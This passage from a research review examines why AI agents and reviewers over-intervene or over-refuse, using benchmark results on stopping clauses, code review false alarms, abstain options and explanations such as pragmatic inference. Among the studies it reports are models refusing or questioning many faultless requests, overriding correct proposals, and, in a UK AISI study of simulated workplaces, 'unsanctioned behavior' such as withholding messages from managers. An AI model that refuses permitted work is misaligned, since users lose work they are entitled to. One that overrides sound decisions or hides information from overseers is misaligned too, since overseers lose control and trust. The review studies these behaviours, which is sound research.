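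Liu and colleagues wrote the strong clause knowing all eight kinds of problem in the test, an advantage most real instructions lack, and several of its checks correspond directly to those problems. They wrote the mild clause as a careful developer who didn't know the benchmark might, so it is the better guide to what a developer could expect.

The results for Opus are harder to interpret because the baseline used Amazon's service and the runs with clauses used Anthropic's. In a separate test with no clause, Opus ran through Anthropic's service in different agent software and stopped on 92% of the tasks where it should have, about as often as with the strong clause. Some of the change in the table may therefore not be due to the wording. DeepSeek ran the same way throughout.

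Half of the tasks in the benchmark call for stopping, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary use. Suppose only 10 requests in 100 were faulty. Based on the figures in the table, with the strong clause Gemini would handle about three more of the faulty requests correctly but fail to complete about six more of the sound ones. Opus would handle one or two more of the faulty requests correctly but fail to complete about 18 more of the sound ones. The clause would be worthwhile for Gemini only if a wrong action did about twice as much harm as an uncompleted task, and for Opus only if it did about 13 times as much.

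### Holding back from acting, or from objecting

An agent passes many of these tests by objecting, for example by reporting that two sources disagree. A code reviewer that rejects correct programs objects too often, so it might do well on the half of the benchmark where the agent is supposed to stop.

Wording that urges restraint in an agent can therefore produce the behavior that a reviewer's developer wants to reduce. The strong clause requires the model to look for faults in the request before doing anything else. With it, Opus refused or questioned 41% of the faultless requests. These count as misses here because the agent didn't do the work, but to the user they would look much like a reviewer's false alarms.

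Telling a reviewer to "check carefully before you act" won't necessarily reduce needless comments. For a reviewer, acting means commenting, and it finds things to comment on by checking carefully.

### Why obeying a ban is easier than judging

A developer could also forbid intervention altogether. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) had models play the author of a forum post that another user had challenged, and measured how often the models chose not to reply. One set of instructions contained no policy. Another told the model to answer a substantive challenge, but said it "may decline" one that was in bad faith, off-topic or dismissable. A third told it to decline every challenge.

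| Model | No policy | May decline poor challenges | Must decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 12.3% | 40.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |

The flat ban worked almost completely. Llama probably obeyed it more often than the table shows, because the program that sorted the replies counted some polite refusals as violations. Zhang and colleagues checked ten of Llama's apparent violations and found that five were refusals with an explanation.

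A model can obey the ban without reading the challenge. It will then ignore fair corrections as well as insults, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall to near zero, and the result doesn't measure its sensitivity to the difference. Similarly, an agent that refused everything in *AGENTABSTAIN* would get every stopping task right but fail every pair, because each pair also includes a task it should carry out.

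The conditional policy leaves models to judge whether to answer, and they responded to it very differently. Five declined more often than with no policy, by 14 to 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't report which challenges deserved an answer under this policy, so the increase could reflect good judgment or indiscriminate reluctance. They describe Llama as failing to follow the policy because it answered everything, but the wording only permits models to decline, so always answering doesn't violate it.

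The ban shows that these models can withhold a reply when told to, so the facilitator models that kept talking despite being told to speak only if absolutely necessary might have followed a stricter order. The comparison isn't exact, because a model in the forum study declined by writing a short marker, whereas the facilitators had to return nothing.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the posts the same and changed only the name of the forum. The prompt asked the model how a typical user there would respond and said it could decline if that was typical. Claude declined 43% of challenges when the forum was Moltbook's community on AI and 98% when it was r/showerthoughts, a Reddit community for idle observations. That is a difference of 55 points, compared with 15 for the conditional policy. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate ranged from about 10% to 75% across ten forums. So a model's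 guess about what people expect can strongly affect whether it acts, at least when the prompt asks for that guess.

### Telling a model to act independently

If some wording makes a model less likely to act, the opposite wording should make it more likely to. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Propensity Inference*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, each offering a chance for "unsanctioned behavior", which means doing something the people in charge would disapprove of, such as withholding a message that a manager should see.

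The researchers varied 12 features of each situation independently and at random, over more than 600,000 runs. One feature was an instruction with five versions, some encouraging the model to act on its own and others to consult people. Another, also with five versions, told the model to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the odds of unsanctioned behavior.

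These two instructions had the largest effects among the six features that did not alter the model's incentives. The other four included the scenario's date and the amount of irrelevant text. Models at every level of capability responded to both instructions. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, the changes were consistent with models following instructions.

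This is good evidence that a sentence about initiative or restraint changes what models do. It is weaker evidence about needless intervention, because some of the unsanctioned acts were omissions, such as not passing on a security incident, and a more independent model might make more omissions as well as intervene more. Because the versions are grouped together, the results also don't show whether telling a model to act independently increased the behavior or telling it to consult people reduced it.

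The study also can't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use, because Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in their first scenarios and revised the scenarios until some appeared. To keep the revisions from favoring any one explanation, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

### General wording and specific wording

The table lists the instructions urging restraint that models received in the studies described so far. An arrow runs from the result without the instruction to the result with it. Many of the studies gave the instruction in every run, so they can't show its effect.

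| Setting | Instruction, in short | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, GPT-5.2 only (Teo and colleagues) | Intervene only if truly necessary (two versions) | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Facilitating discussions (Tsirmpas and colleagues) | Respond only if absolutely necessary | No comparison; five of six models nearly always spoke | Not measured |
| Arithmetic with a code tool (Qian and colleagues) | Use tools only when necessary | No comparison; needless use on about 60% to 80% of solvable questions | Not measured |
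| Code review (Jin and Chen) | Ignore indentation errors and missing type hints | No comparison; few complaints about style | No comparison |
| Moderation (*GMP*) | Treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed | No comparison | No comparison |
| Questions with an unneeded tool (Paturi and colleagues) | Tools are optional; use one only if the question requires it | Needless calls not reported; correct answers 63.5% → 88.0% | Needed calls not made: about 4% → 9% |
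| Fetching personal data (*OverAct*) | State the request, then do only that | Tools called per tool needed: 1.72 → 1.74 | Needed tools not called: 7% → 4% |
| The same | Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.72 → 1.42 | 7% → 11% |
| The same | Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.72 → 1.18 | 7% → 14% |
| The same | Ask if the request is ambiguous | 1.72 → 1.09 | 7% → 26% |
| The same | Use only the tools on this exact list | 1.72 → 0.96 | 7% → 5% |
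| The same, vaguer requests only | Call only what the user's exact words require | Ratio fell by 24% | Not given here |
| Agent tasks, average of three models (Liu and colleagues) | Mild clause: you may ask or decline | Failures to stop: 45% → 29% | 11% → 18% |
| The same | Strong clause: check four things, and stop if one fails | 45% → 22% | 11% → 21% |
| Replying to challenges (Zhang and colleagues) | You may decline poor challenges | Fewer replies from five of six models; none classed as needless | Not measured |
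| The same | Decline to respond | Replies fell to between 0% and 6.5% | Every challenge that deserved a reply, if obeyed |
| Simulated workplaces (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Don't do what humans would disapprove of | Less unsanctioned behavior | Not measured |

Three of the studies told models to act only when "necessary". Only the tutoring study also tested prompts without that instruction, and adding it did not restrain a model that already intervened every time.

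Odds help explain the difference between that failure and the success of the clauses for agents. The mild clause roughly halved the odds of failing to stop for all three models, and the strong clause cut them to between about a quarter and a third. Halving the odds would lower the rate to 33% for a model that intervenes half the time. A model that intervenes 99.8% of the time would still intervene 99.6% of the time if its odds were halved, and about 99.2% if they were cut to a quarter. An instruction to GPT-5.2 could therefore have cut the odds as much as those clauses did without noticeably changing how often it intervened.

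Specific wording worked better in the two studies that allow a comparison. In *OverAct*, the exact list of tools worked better than the broader appeals to restraint. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, the strong clause worked better than the mild one for Gemini and DeepSeek, but not for Opus. The strong clause is also a command, while the mild one is only a permission, so some of the strong clause's effect may come from its force rather than its detail.

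In both studies, the specific wording also gave the model information about the right response. "Only if necessary" doesn't, so a model that can't distinguish the cases that need action can follow it only by acting less often in every kind of case. A developer who knows what a needless intervention looks like in a particular job can describe it, which gives the model a criterion besides its own judgment of what is necessary.

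## Does an explicit option to do nothing reduce intervention?

Restraint wording tells a model to act less often, but it may leave the model with nothing to write when it doesn't act. An explicit option to do nothing gives it a response to write. For example, a developer who tells a code reviewer to "comment only when necessary" can add "If the function is correct, reply 'No issues found'", so that approval counts as a complete review. That should remove the penalty for an empty review (S in the threshold formula). Such options often reduce needless interventions, but some models ignore them and others use them too much.

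### Output forms that ask for a finding

The layout of an answer alone can produce interventions. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage in which an annotator had marked four language errors. GPT-4o reported one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six, and the extra five were trivial or not errors, such as the spacing before a full stop. A suggested number can also reduce how many errors a model reports, as in another case where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 to two when the prompt suggested two. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the effect is.

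Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a milder demand, a form with a required field for a recommendation. Each of the 96 invented tasks has seven people with preferred positions on a policy map and seven policies to choose from. The chosen policy must lie within a set distance of one protected person's position, and the best policy within that limit has the smallest total distance from everyone.

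A reviewer model saw the task and one proposed policy. Ali varied whether the proposal was the best policy, broke the limit, or met the limit without being the best. The reviewer filled in a form with the relevant distances, its judgment of whether the proposal broke the limit, and a recommended policy. Under the rule Ali calls broad override, the recommendation became the final decision. The reviewer could keep the proposal by recommending it again, but the form had no separate answer for that.

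Ali used two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each of them changed 85 of the 96 correct proposals to a worse policy.

The form is probably only partly to blame. When Ali had the same models choose a policy themselves, Qwen picked the best one in 8 of the 96 tasks and Mistral in 4. A reviewer that ignored the proposal and recommended its own choice would therefore have replaced about as many correct proposals with wrong ones as these two did. The required field did most of its harm on tasks the models couldn't solve. In an easier version, where only one policy met the limit, Qwen replaced 8 of 96 correct proposals with wrong ones and Mistral 5, although they still had to recommend something.

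### Retain, replace or escalate

Ali then added a field with three choices to the form. The reviewer should "retain" a proposal that satisfied both duties, "replace" it only if a named alternative was better, and "escalate" if it couldn't verify the comparison. Ali ran this version on 48 of the tasks, with all three kinds of proposal for each, and neither model ever escalated.

| Proposal | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
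|---|---|---|
| The best policy (48) | Kept all 48 | Replaced all 48, three of them with a policy that broke the limit |
| Breaks the limit (48) | Kept 19, repaired 27 | Repaired 47 |
| Meets the limit but isn't the best (48) | Kept all 48 | Replaced 46, finding the best policy in 30 cases and breaking the limit in 5 |

On the same 48 tasks, Qwen spoiled 39 correct proposals with the original form, and Mistral spoiled 43. With the new field, Qwen spoiled none and Mistral spoiled 48.

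Qwen's restraint meant that it made none of the available improvements and kept 19 proposals that broke the limit, even though it had copied the relevant figures onto the form correctly.

Inability alone does not easily explain Mistral's replacements. In 30 tasks, it recommended the best policy when a different one was proposed, but replaced the best policy when that was the proposal. Ali describes Mistral as treating the menu as a mandate to replace. This is the closest result so far to a model reading its role as a call to act, and it occurred even though Mistral could answer "retain".

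The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having that answer. The new field came with definitions, and the wording "replace only when a named alternative is better" itself encourages restraint, so Qwen might have changed its behavior because of the definitions. The study also has a single author and tested two small, compressed models on artificial tasks whose right answers a program can calculate. Larger models might respond differently.

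### Requiring proof before a replacement counts

Ali's other remedy, the evidence gate, keeps the reviewer's instructions the same but adds a program that checks the completed form against the task's data. The program accepts a replacement only if the form correctly shows that the original proposal broke the limit and that the replacement doesn't. Otherwise, it keeps the original proposal.

The gate is designed to protect every correct proposal, since a correct proposal breaks no limit, but this design also blocks every improvement to a proposal that already meets the limit. In the experiment's map tasks with the original form, the gate saved 85 correct proposals for each model and blocked only 2 improvements by Qwen and 6 by Mistral.

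The downside was much greater in a second set of 96 tasks, where the reviewer chose a portfolio of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the best one had the largest total benefit.

| Portfolio reviews without the gate | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled (of 96) | 57 | 39 |
| Acceptable proposals changed to the best one (of 96) | 49 | 84 |

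The gate would have prevented all of these changes, good and bad. Among portfolios that break no rule, it increases the number that end up being the best only if more than 46% were already the best before Qwen's review, or more than 68% before Mistral's. The gate also blocked two of Qwen's successful repairs of rule-breaking portfolios because the form didn't contain valid proof.

Ali also tried the gate on map proposals the models had written themselves. Qwen's reviews corrected 2 wrong choices and spoiled 7 of the 8 right ones without the gate, but corrected 1 and spoiled none with it. For Mistral, the gate blocked 6 corrections as well as 4 needless changes.

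This kind of gate suits duties that a program can check, such as a spending limit, but it would be little use to a reviewer judging whether an essay is persuasive.

### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

Researchers have tested many more models with permission to do nothing, using multiple-choice questions from which they removed the correct answer. The model should then decline to choose, and picking any of the remaining options is a false alarm.

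Early models rarely declined when given the option. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), even the largest model chose "none of the above" less often than it should have. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with "none of the above," and every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose it less than half the time.

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) did not give models an explicit option to do nothing. They gave models sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the choices 1 and 4, and told them to respond only with A or B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected, but when the prompt warned that the right answer might be missing, it objected or gave the right answer 99% of the time. The same warning raised GPT-4o's rate only from 0% to 0.9%, although GPT-4o made no mistakes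 when the right answer was listed. The warning implied that models could object, but the instructions still allowed only A or B.

People also varied. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers three such questions among 27 ordinary ones. They report that over 80% of the volunteers struggled, but their other figures contradict this. The average score was 2.02 out of 3 and 14 people caught none, so at least 29 of the 50 must have caught all three.

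### Naming the possibility that nothing is right

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared three ways of permitting inaction on newer models. They removed the correct option from about 1,100 ten-option mathematics questions, after discarding questions where another option could also be correct. The model could always answer "ABSTAIN". The prompt set the score at 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

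One version added only an instruction to maximize the expected score. The second included an instruction to abstain if unsure, and the third included one to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often each model still picked a wrong option, counting only questions it had answered correctly all three times when the right option was present.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
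|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Mentioning uncertainty made no consistent difference, and it slightly increased wrong picks for three of the models. If a model has correctly worked out an answer that isn't on the list, uncertainty gives it no reason to abstain. Only the sentence about missing answers reduced wrong picks for every model. "ABSTAIN" was available throughout, so offering a named response was evidently not enough without a reason to use it. Even with the sentence about missing answers, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19%.

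*SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives weak evidence in the same direction. It had three small models select every correct option one at a time until they chose a stopping option. The share of questions they got fully right was 1 to 2 percentage points higher when the stopping option was "none of the above" than when it was "I don't know".

### A printed option and a permission in the instructions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether inaction works better as one of the listed choices. Models read a passage and answered questions about it, and two in five questions had no correct answer among the choices. In one format, the instructions told the model to write "none" if the answer was missing, while in the other, "None of these answers is correct" was one of the choices. Each format kept the number of choices constant, so it didn't reveal which questions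 were missing their answer. The table shows results for 7 of the 11 models.

| Model | Wrong pick, permission in the instructions | Wrong pick, printed option | Declined an answerable question, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
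| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0% | 38.0% | 26.8% |

The printed option reduced wrong picks for all 11 models, from an average of 57% to 38%, and helped the weaker models most. Guessing could explain some of that, since a model choosing at random among four choices would pick the printed option a quarter of the time, but Qwen3-8B's wrong picks fell by more than half. On a second set of passages, four of the five strongest models did almost equally well in both formats.

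Eltahir and colleagues don't report how often models declined questions that had an answer when the instructions gave permission to decline. They do report it for a third format, in which the model matched five questions to one shared list and could answer "none". Ten of the 11 models declined more of these questions with the printed option than in the shared-list format. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 27% with the printed option and 14% with the shared list. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning beforehand, so they might have handled questions with and without an answer better if they had had time to think.

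Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong choices look plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), they chose it for 93% to 100% of lists of random choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. Similarly, models rarely call a randomly chosen tool.

### When the option invites its own use

An option to do nothing also comes from the developer, so a cooperative listener might expect it to have a use. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions that had a definite answer. The three models tested then chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Relabeling the answers as A, B and C made little difference.

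Adding an "Unknown" option to ordinary multiple-choice questions hardly changed the results. The models already answered those questions more accurately without it, so there may have been fewer uncertain answers for the option to change.

### "No comment" as a code review

Some code-review prompts include an answer for code that needs no changes. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing proposed code changes, uses a prompt with the instruction to output "No comment." if the change is "100% correct". That standard is very high, since almost any code could be a little better. The prompt also describes the job as providing "actionable review comments".

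*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes two prompts used at the telecommunications company. The simple prompt instructs the model to "refrain from commenting" on satisfactory code. The model must therefore stay silent, with no set phrase to write instead, which is what the facilitator models that nearly always spoke had trouble doing. The detailed prompt lists many kinds of defect and requests about 200 words if the model finds a critical one, but provides no answer for when it finds none.

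Measuring the effect of these phrases would require running the same reviewer on the same correct and faulty code with and without them. The option to approve clearly isn't enough to prevent false rejections, since all three of Jin and Chen's prompts allowed approval and the models still rejected much of the correct code.

### Cancelling the demand or moving the threshold

Cancelling an implied demand also raises the threshold, because S drops out of the formula. But the threshold should rise only as far as the harm from the two kinds of error justifies, and models should still act in clear cases. Most of these options had a broader effect. Qwen kept proposals even when its own form documented a violation, and models declined true-or-false questions they could answer. For these models, the option mainly moved the threshold, which reduced false alarms but increased misses. For Mistral, it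 neither cancelled an implied demand nor moved the threshold.

Kim and Jung's sentence about missing answers is the best candidate for wording that really cancels an implied call to act. A multiple-choice question implies that one of the choices is right, and the sentence withdraws that assumption. It cut wrong picks from an average of 36% to 21%, while changing the stated penalty for a wrong pick had almost no effect. With 4 points for a correct answer, raising the penalty from half a point to 2 points should raise how confident a model must be before answering from 11% to 33%. Yet GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong picks stayed at about 13%, and the other models' rates changed little. However, Kim and Jung didn't offer "ABSTAIN" on questions that had a right answer, so the sentence may also make models decline questions they should answer.

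Some models also find reasons to disregard the sentence. One question was, in effect, how large a group must be before it has to contain either three people who all know each other or two who don't. GPT-5-mini worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 wasn't among the choices. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and wrote, "Given the provided choices, the intended answer must be 6."

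## Is pragmatic inference the cause, or does something else explain the pattern?

When GPT-5-mini wrote that "the intended answer must be 6", it was guessing what the question's author had in mind. The pragmatic hypothesis requires models to make similar guesses about roles and act on them. Models are fairly good at working out what people imply, but at least five other explanations also predict too much intervention, and most experiments so far can't distinguish between them.

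### Can models work out what a speaker implies?

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested models on 520 questions about conversations in which someone means more than they say. The questions covered polite deceptions, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. In an invented example of an indirect request, a host says "It's cold in here" to a guest standing beside an open window, and the model has to pick the interpretation that the host wants the window shut.

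When the prompt included a summary of Grice's theory, GPT-4o scored higher than people had in an earlier study. Phi-4, a smaller model, gained the most, rising 9.6 percentage points above its better score without a theory and reaching the human level. Llama-3.1-8B gained the least, 3.2 points. Naming a theory without explaining it added about one to three points for the larger models.

*Implicature in Interaction* compared how models and people interpret three kinds of implied message, including veiled requests for help such as "I don't know how to start this assignment". The larger models' interpretations were closer to people's. According to Sato and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models do better on such tasks than the base models they come from. If roles work by implicature, instruction tuning might therefore make models more responsive to them.

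But resolving an implicature in a quiz doesn't show that implicature governs what a model does under a role prompt. The researcher points to a remark, asks what the speaker meant and lists the possible answers, while a developer who writes "You are a code reviewer" does none of this. Reminding models of Grice's theory raised their scores, so they evidently don't always use the skill unprompted. The quiz also gives little idea of how often models find implications that aren't there, because Sato and colleagues used only the parts of the collection that concern non-literal meaning.

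Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, divided pragmatic reasoning into steps and had language models carry out some of them. The models were good at proposing alternatives, such as possible interpretations of a remark, but less good at evaluating them by the formal measures that linguistic theories use. A reviewer model with the same weakness might readily propose "the developer suspects a fault" without checking whether the rest of the prompt supports it. The study didn't include role prompts, so this is only a possibility.

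### Separating ability from readiness

Jin and Chen's figures for GPT-4o show how much of its over-rejection could come from being unable to judge code. Sensitivity (d′) is a reviewer's ability to tell faulty code from correct code, and the criterion (c) is its reluctance to report a fault. H is the share of buggy functions it rejects, and F is the share of correct functions it rejects.

| GPT-4o on HumanEval | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
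|---|---|---|
| Buggy functions rejected | 160 of 164 | 164 of 164 |
| Correct functions rejected | 43 of 164 | 96 of 164 |
| H | 0.976 | 0.997 after correction |
| F | 0.262 | 0.585 |
| z(H) | 1.97 | 2.74 |
| z(F) | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.7 | −1.5 |

The second column needs a correction because a hit rate of exactly 100% would make z(H) infinite. A standard remedy is to count half a miss, which gives 163.5 out of 164.

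Asking for an explanation hardly changed GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′), but it moved the criterion (c) a long way toward rejection. The sensitivity figure is uncertain, because a model that missed nothing in 164 functions could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, d′ would be 1.9 and c would be −1.2, still a clear move toward rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed a few bugs under both prompts, so its figures need no correction. Its d′ went from 2.6 to 2.7 and its c from −0.7 to −0.9.

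A shift in the criterion fits several explanations equally well. For a reviewer that weighs the evidence ideally, e^(−d′c) equals the odds that a function is faulty before anyone reads it, multiplied by the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. For GPT-4o, it is about 6 with the verdict alone and about 42 with an explanation. The next table lists beliefs that could produce these values. Each row changes one belief and otherwise assumes that half the functions are faulty, that both errors do equal harm and that an empty review carries no penalty.

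| Belief that would explain the criterion | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of functions that are faulty | 85% | 98% |
| Harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm | 6 times | 42 times |
| Cost of an empty review (S), relative to a false alarm | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first row is the inference about the case, and the third is the inference about the request. The second is a rival explanation that needs no inference about why anyone assigned the role. All three predict the same hits and false alarms, so collecting more of these counts won't show which one is correct.

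### A reviewer that can't tell good code from bad

Inability explains some false alarms. Crupi and colleagues read through a sample of wrong verdicts and found that hallucination was the most common reason for rejecting correct code, at 33%. The models rejected functions for statements they didn't contain, or for lacking features they had. Other rejections came from missing context, as when a model rejected code from Java's standard library because it didn't have the definition.

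Most of GPT-4o's false alarms on this test came from its readiness to reject. If inability were the whole explanation, rewording the request without improving the analysis would leave the verdicts roughly unchanged, but GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct functions with one prompt and 59% with the other. An inaccurate reviewer with no bias toward either verdict would also make errors in both directions. With a d′ of 2.6 and a criterion of zero, it would reject about 10% of the correct functions and miss about 10% of the buggy ones, whereas GPT-4o missed almost none.

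The HumanEval bugs were artificial and probably easy to find, which would raise d′. Inability matters much more in the security reviews, where the average model could barely tell vulnerable code from harmless code. A model that learns little from the code has to rely on its prior assumptions, so any assumption about its role has more influence. The tutoring result fits this, since models that correctly judged the student to be right left almost all of those students alone.

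### Training that rewards visible work

Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters may prefer a review with comments to an empty one, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to comment without inferring anything about a particular developer. Two earlier results support this explanation. Simulated forum participants replied 97% of the time even though they had no duty to intervene, and models trained with no penalty for tool calls learned to make more of them.

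In *Implicature in Interaction*, participants rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt had told the model to address what the user implied. In a follow-up, they also chose those replies more often in direct comparisons. Training on such preferences could teach a model to look for unstated requests. Training would then be the cause of the pragmatic inference, not an alternative explanation. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore can't show which explanation is right, because the model could intervene more after training under either one.

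The explanations predict different results when approval takes as much writing as rejection. Needless rejections should fall if models intervene because training rewarded visible output, but continue if models are responding to an implied request to find faults. Jin and Chen's explanation prompt comes close to this test because it asked the model to explain either verdict. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's false alarms more than the fullest prompt's additional request for a fix did, even though only a rejection called for a fix. A simple preference for longer answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

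It is also hard to explain by a fixed habit of replying why Claude declined more than twice as many challenges when only the forum's name changed. But the prompt in that experiment asked the model to imitate a typical user, so the result shows only that an explicit instruction can override the habit. The habit may still influence the model when there is no such instruction.

### Forms, labels and the word "no"

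If the output form causes over-intervention, changing the form's fields and labels should change how often it happens, and deleting the role should not. The required recommendation field in Ali's experiment had this kind of effect. Even a plain yes-or-no question can bias the answer.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a tendency to agree and instead found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" made "no" 31% to 203% more common than B had been, depending on the model. In Jin and Chen's prompts, answering "No" meant rejecting the code.

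*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates three things that a yes-or-no answer combines: the verdict, the word and the position of the option. Huang tested ten leading models on 20 moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million calls. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also reversed the order of the answer options and replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. He measured how strongly the verdict, word and position each affected the answer, on a scale from −1 to +1.

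Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking off, had a pull of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the option printed last. It had almost no preference between the verdicts themselves. In Jin and Chen's tests, the same model rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval functions with the shortest prompt. Some of those rejections may have come from its pull toward the word "No". That pull is probably weaker in code review, though, because whether a function is correct usually has a clearer answer than a moral dilemma does.

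GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning, by contrast, hardly favored either word, but it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whatever the answers were called. A reviewer with that preference would approve too much code if asked "Is this code correct?" and reject too much if asked "Does this code contain a fault?" Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small pulls of any kind, so these biases aren't inevitable.

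The answer word can't explain why GPT-4o's false alarms more than doubled when the prompt asked for an explanation, because "No" meant rejection with or without that request. Mahmud's hardware reviewers answered "correct" or "buggy" and still had far more false alarms than misses. The choice of answer words may add to the false alarms in some tests, but it isn't the whole cause.

### Treating a miss as the worse mistake

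A model might reject doubtful code because it treats a missed bug as worse than a false alarm. If so, telling it that an empty review is welcome should make little difference, since a missed bug would do as much harm as before. Telling it how much harm a false alarm does should make a large difference.

The available evidence suggests models don't adjust much to the consequences of a mistake. In Kim and Jung's multiple-choice test, changing the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, agents were about as cautious with requests for information as with tasks that would change something. Neither experiment involved a reviewer. A model could have learned a general rule such as "when in doubt, flag it" without weighing the consequences in each case.

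A fixed belief about costs also can't account for the rise in GPT-4o's implied ratio from 6 to 42 when the prompt asked for an explanation, since asking for one doesn't make a missed bug seven times as harmful. The request might suggest that the review is important, but then the model would be inferring the costs from what the developer asked for, which is a pragmatic explanation. Roles raise the same difficulty, because a listener could reasonably infer from "You are a security reviewer" that somebody cares a great deal about misses.

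For Jin and Chen, the choice of prompt depends partly on which errors a team most wants to avoid. A team that can't accept faulty code might deliberately use a stricter prompt and tolerate more false alarms, while a team that wants to avoid needless rework should use a looser one. A high false-alarm rate is therefore a mistake only if it doesn't match what the team wants.

### Expecting a problem because it looks like a test

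Many of the cases in these studies look like exam questions. A model might infer that nobody would show it a short function and a specification unless there were a problem to find. This resembles the inference about the case, but it is based on the exam-like format instead of the role. If so, the model should report problems just as often without a role, and less often when the same function arrives as part of ordinary work.

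Models sometimes reason about the person who set a test, as GPT-5-mini did when it referred to the "intended answer". But half the functions in Jin and Chen's experiment did contain bugs, so a model that suspected bugs in some of them would have been right. Suspicion alone could explain GPT-4o's verdicts only if the model expected bugs in at least 85% of the functions.

The hardware results give some indirect evidence against this explanation. Most of Mahmud's circuits came from a public benchmark, and the reviewer with the fewest false alarms was a newer model that rejected fewer than 2% of the correct circuits. If newer models are better at recognizing tests, and recognizing a test makes them expect a fault, that model should have had one of the highest false-alarm rates. But it may have read the circuits well enough to overcome that expectation.

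Jin and Chen suggest another reason models may wrongly flag code, one that doesn't depend on the role or the test. Boundary mistakes are common in real code, and models may treat such "bug priors" as proof that a particular function is wrong. A model with this tendency would be biased toward finding faults in any code it judged. Stating the actual base rate should correct this bias whether or not the prompt included a role.

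### Models that prefer to do nothing

If models had a general urge to act, they would favor action even when nobody has given them a role. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) found the opposite, as 404 Media reported in *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

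In their first study, the researchers gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people, whether or not acting would break a moral rule (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

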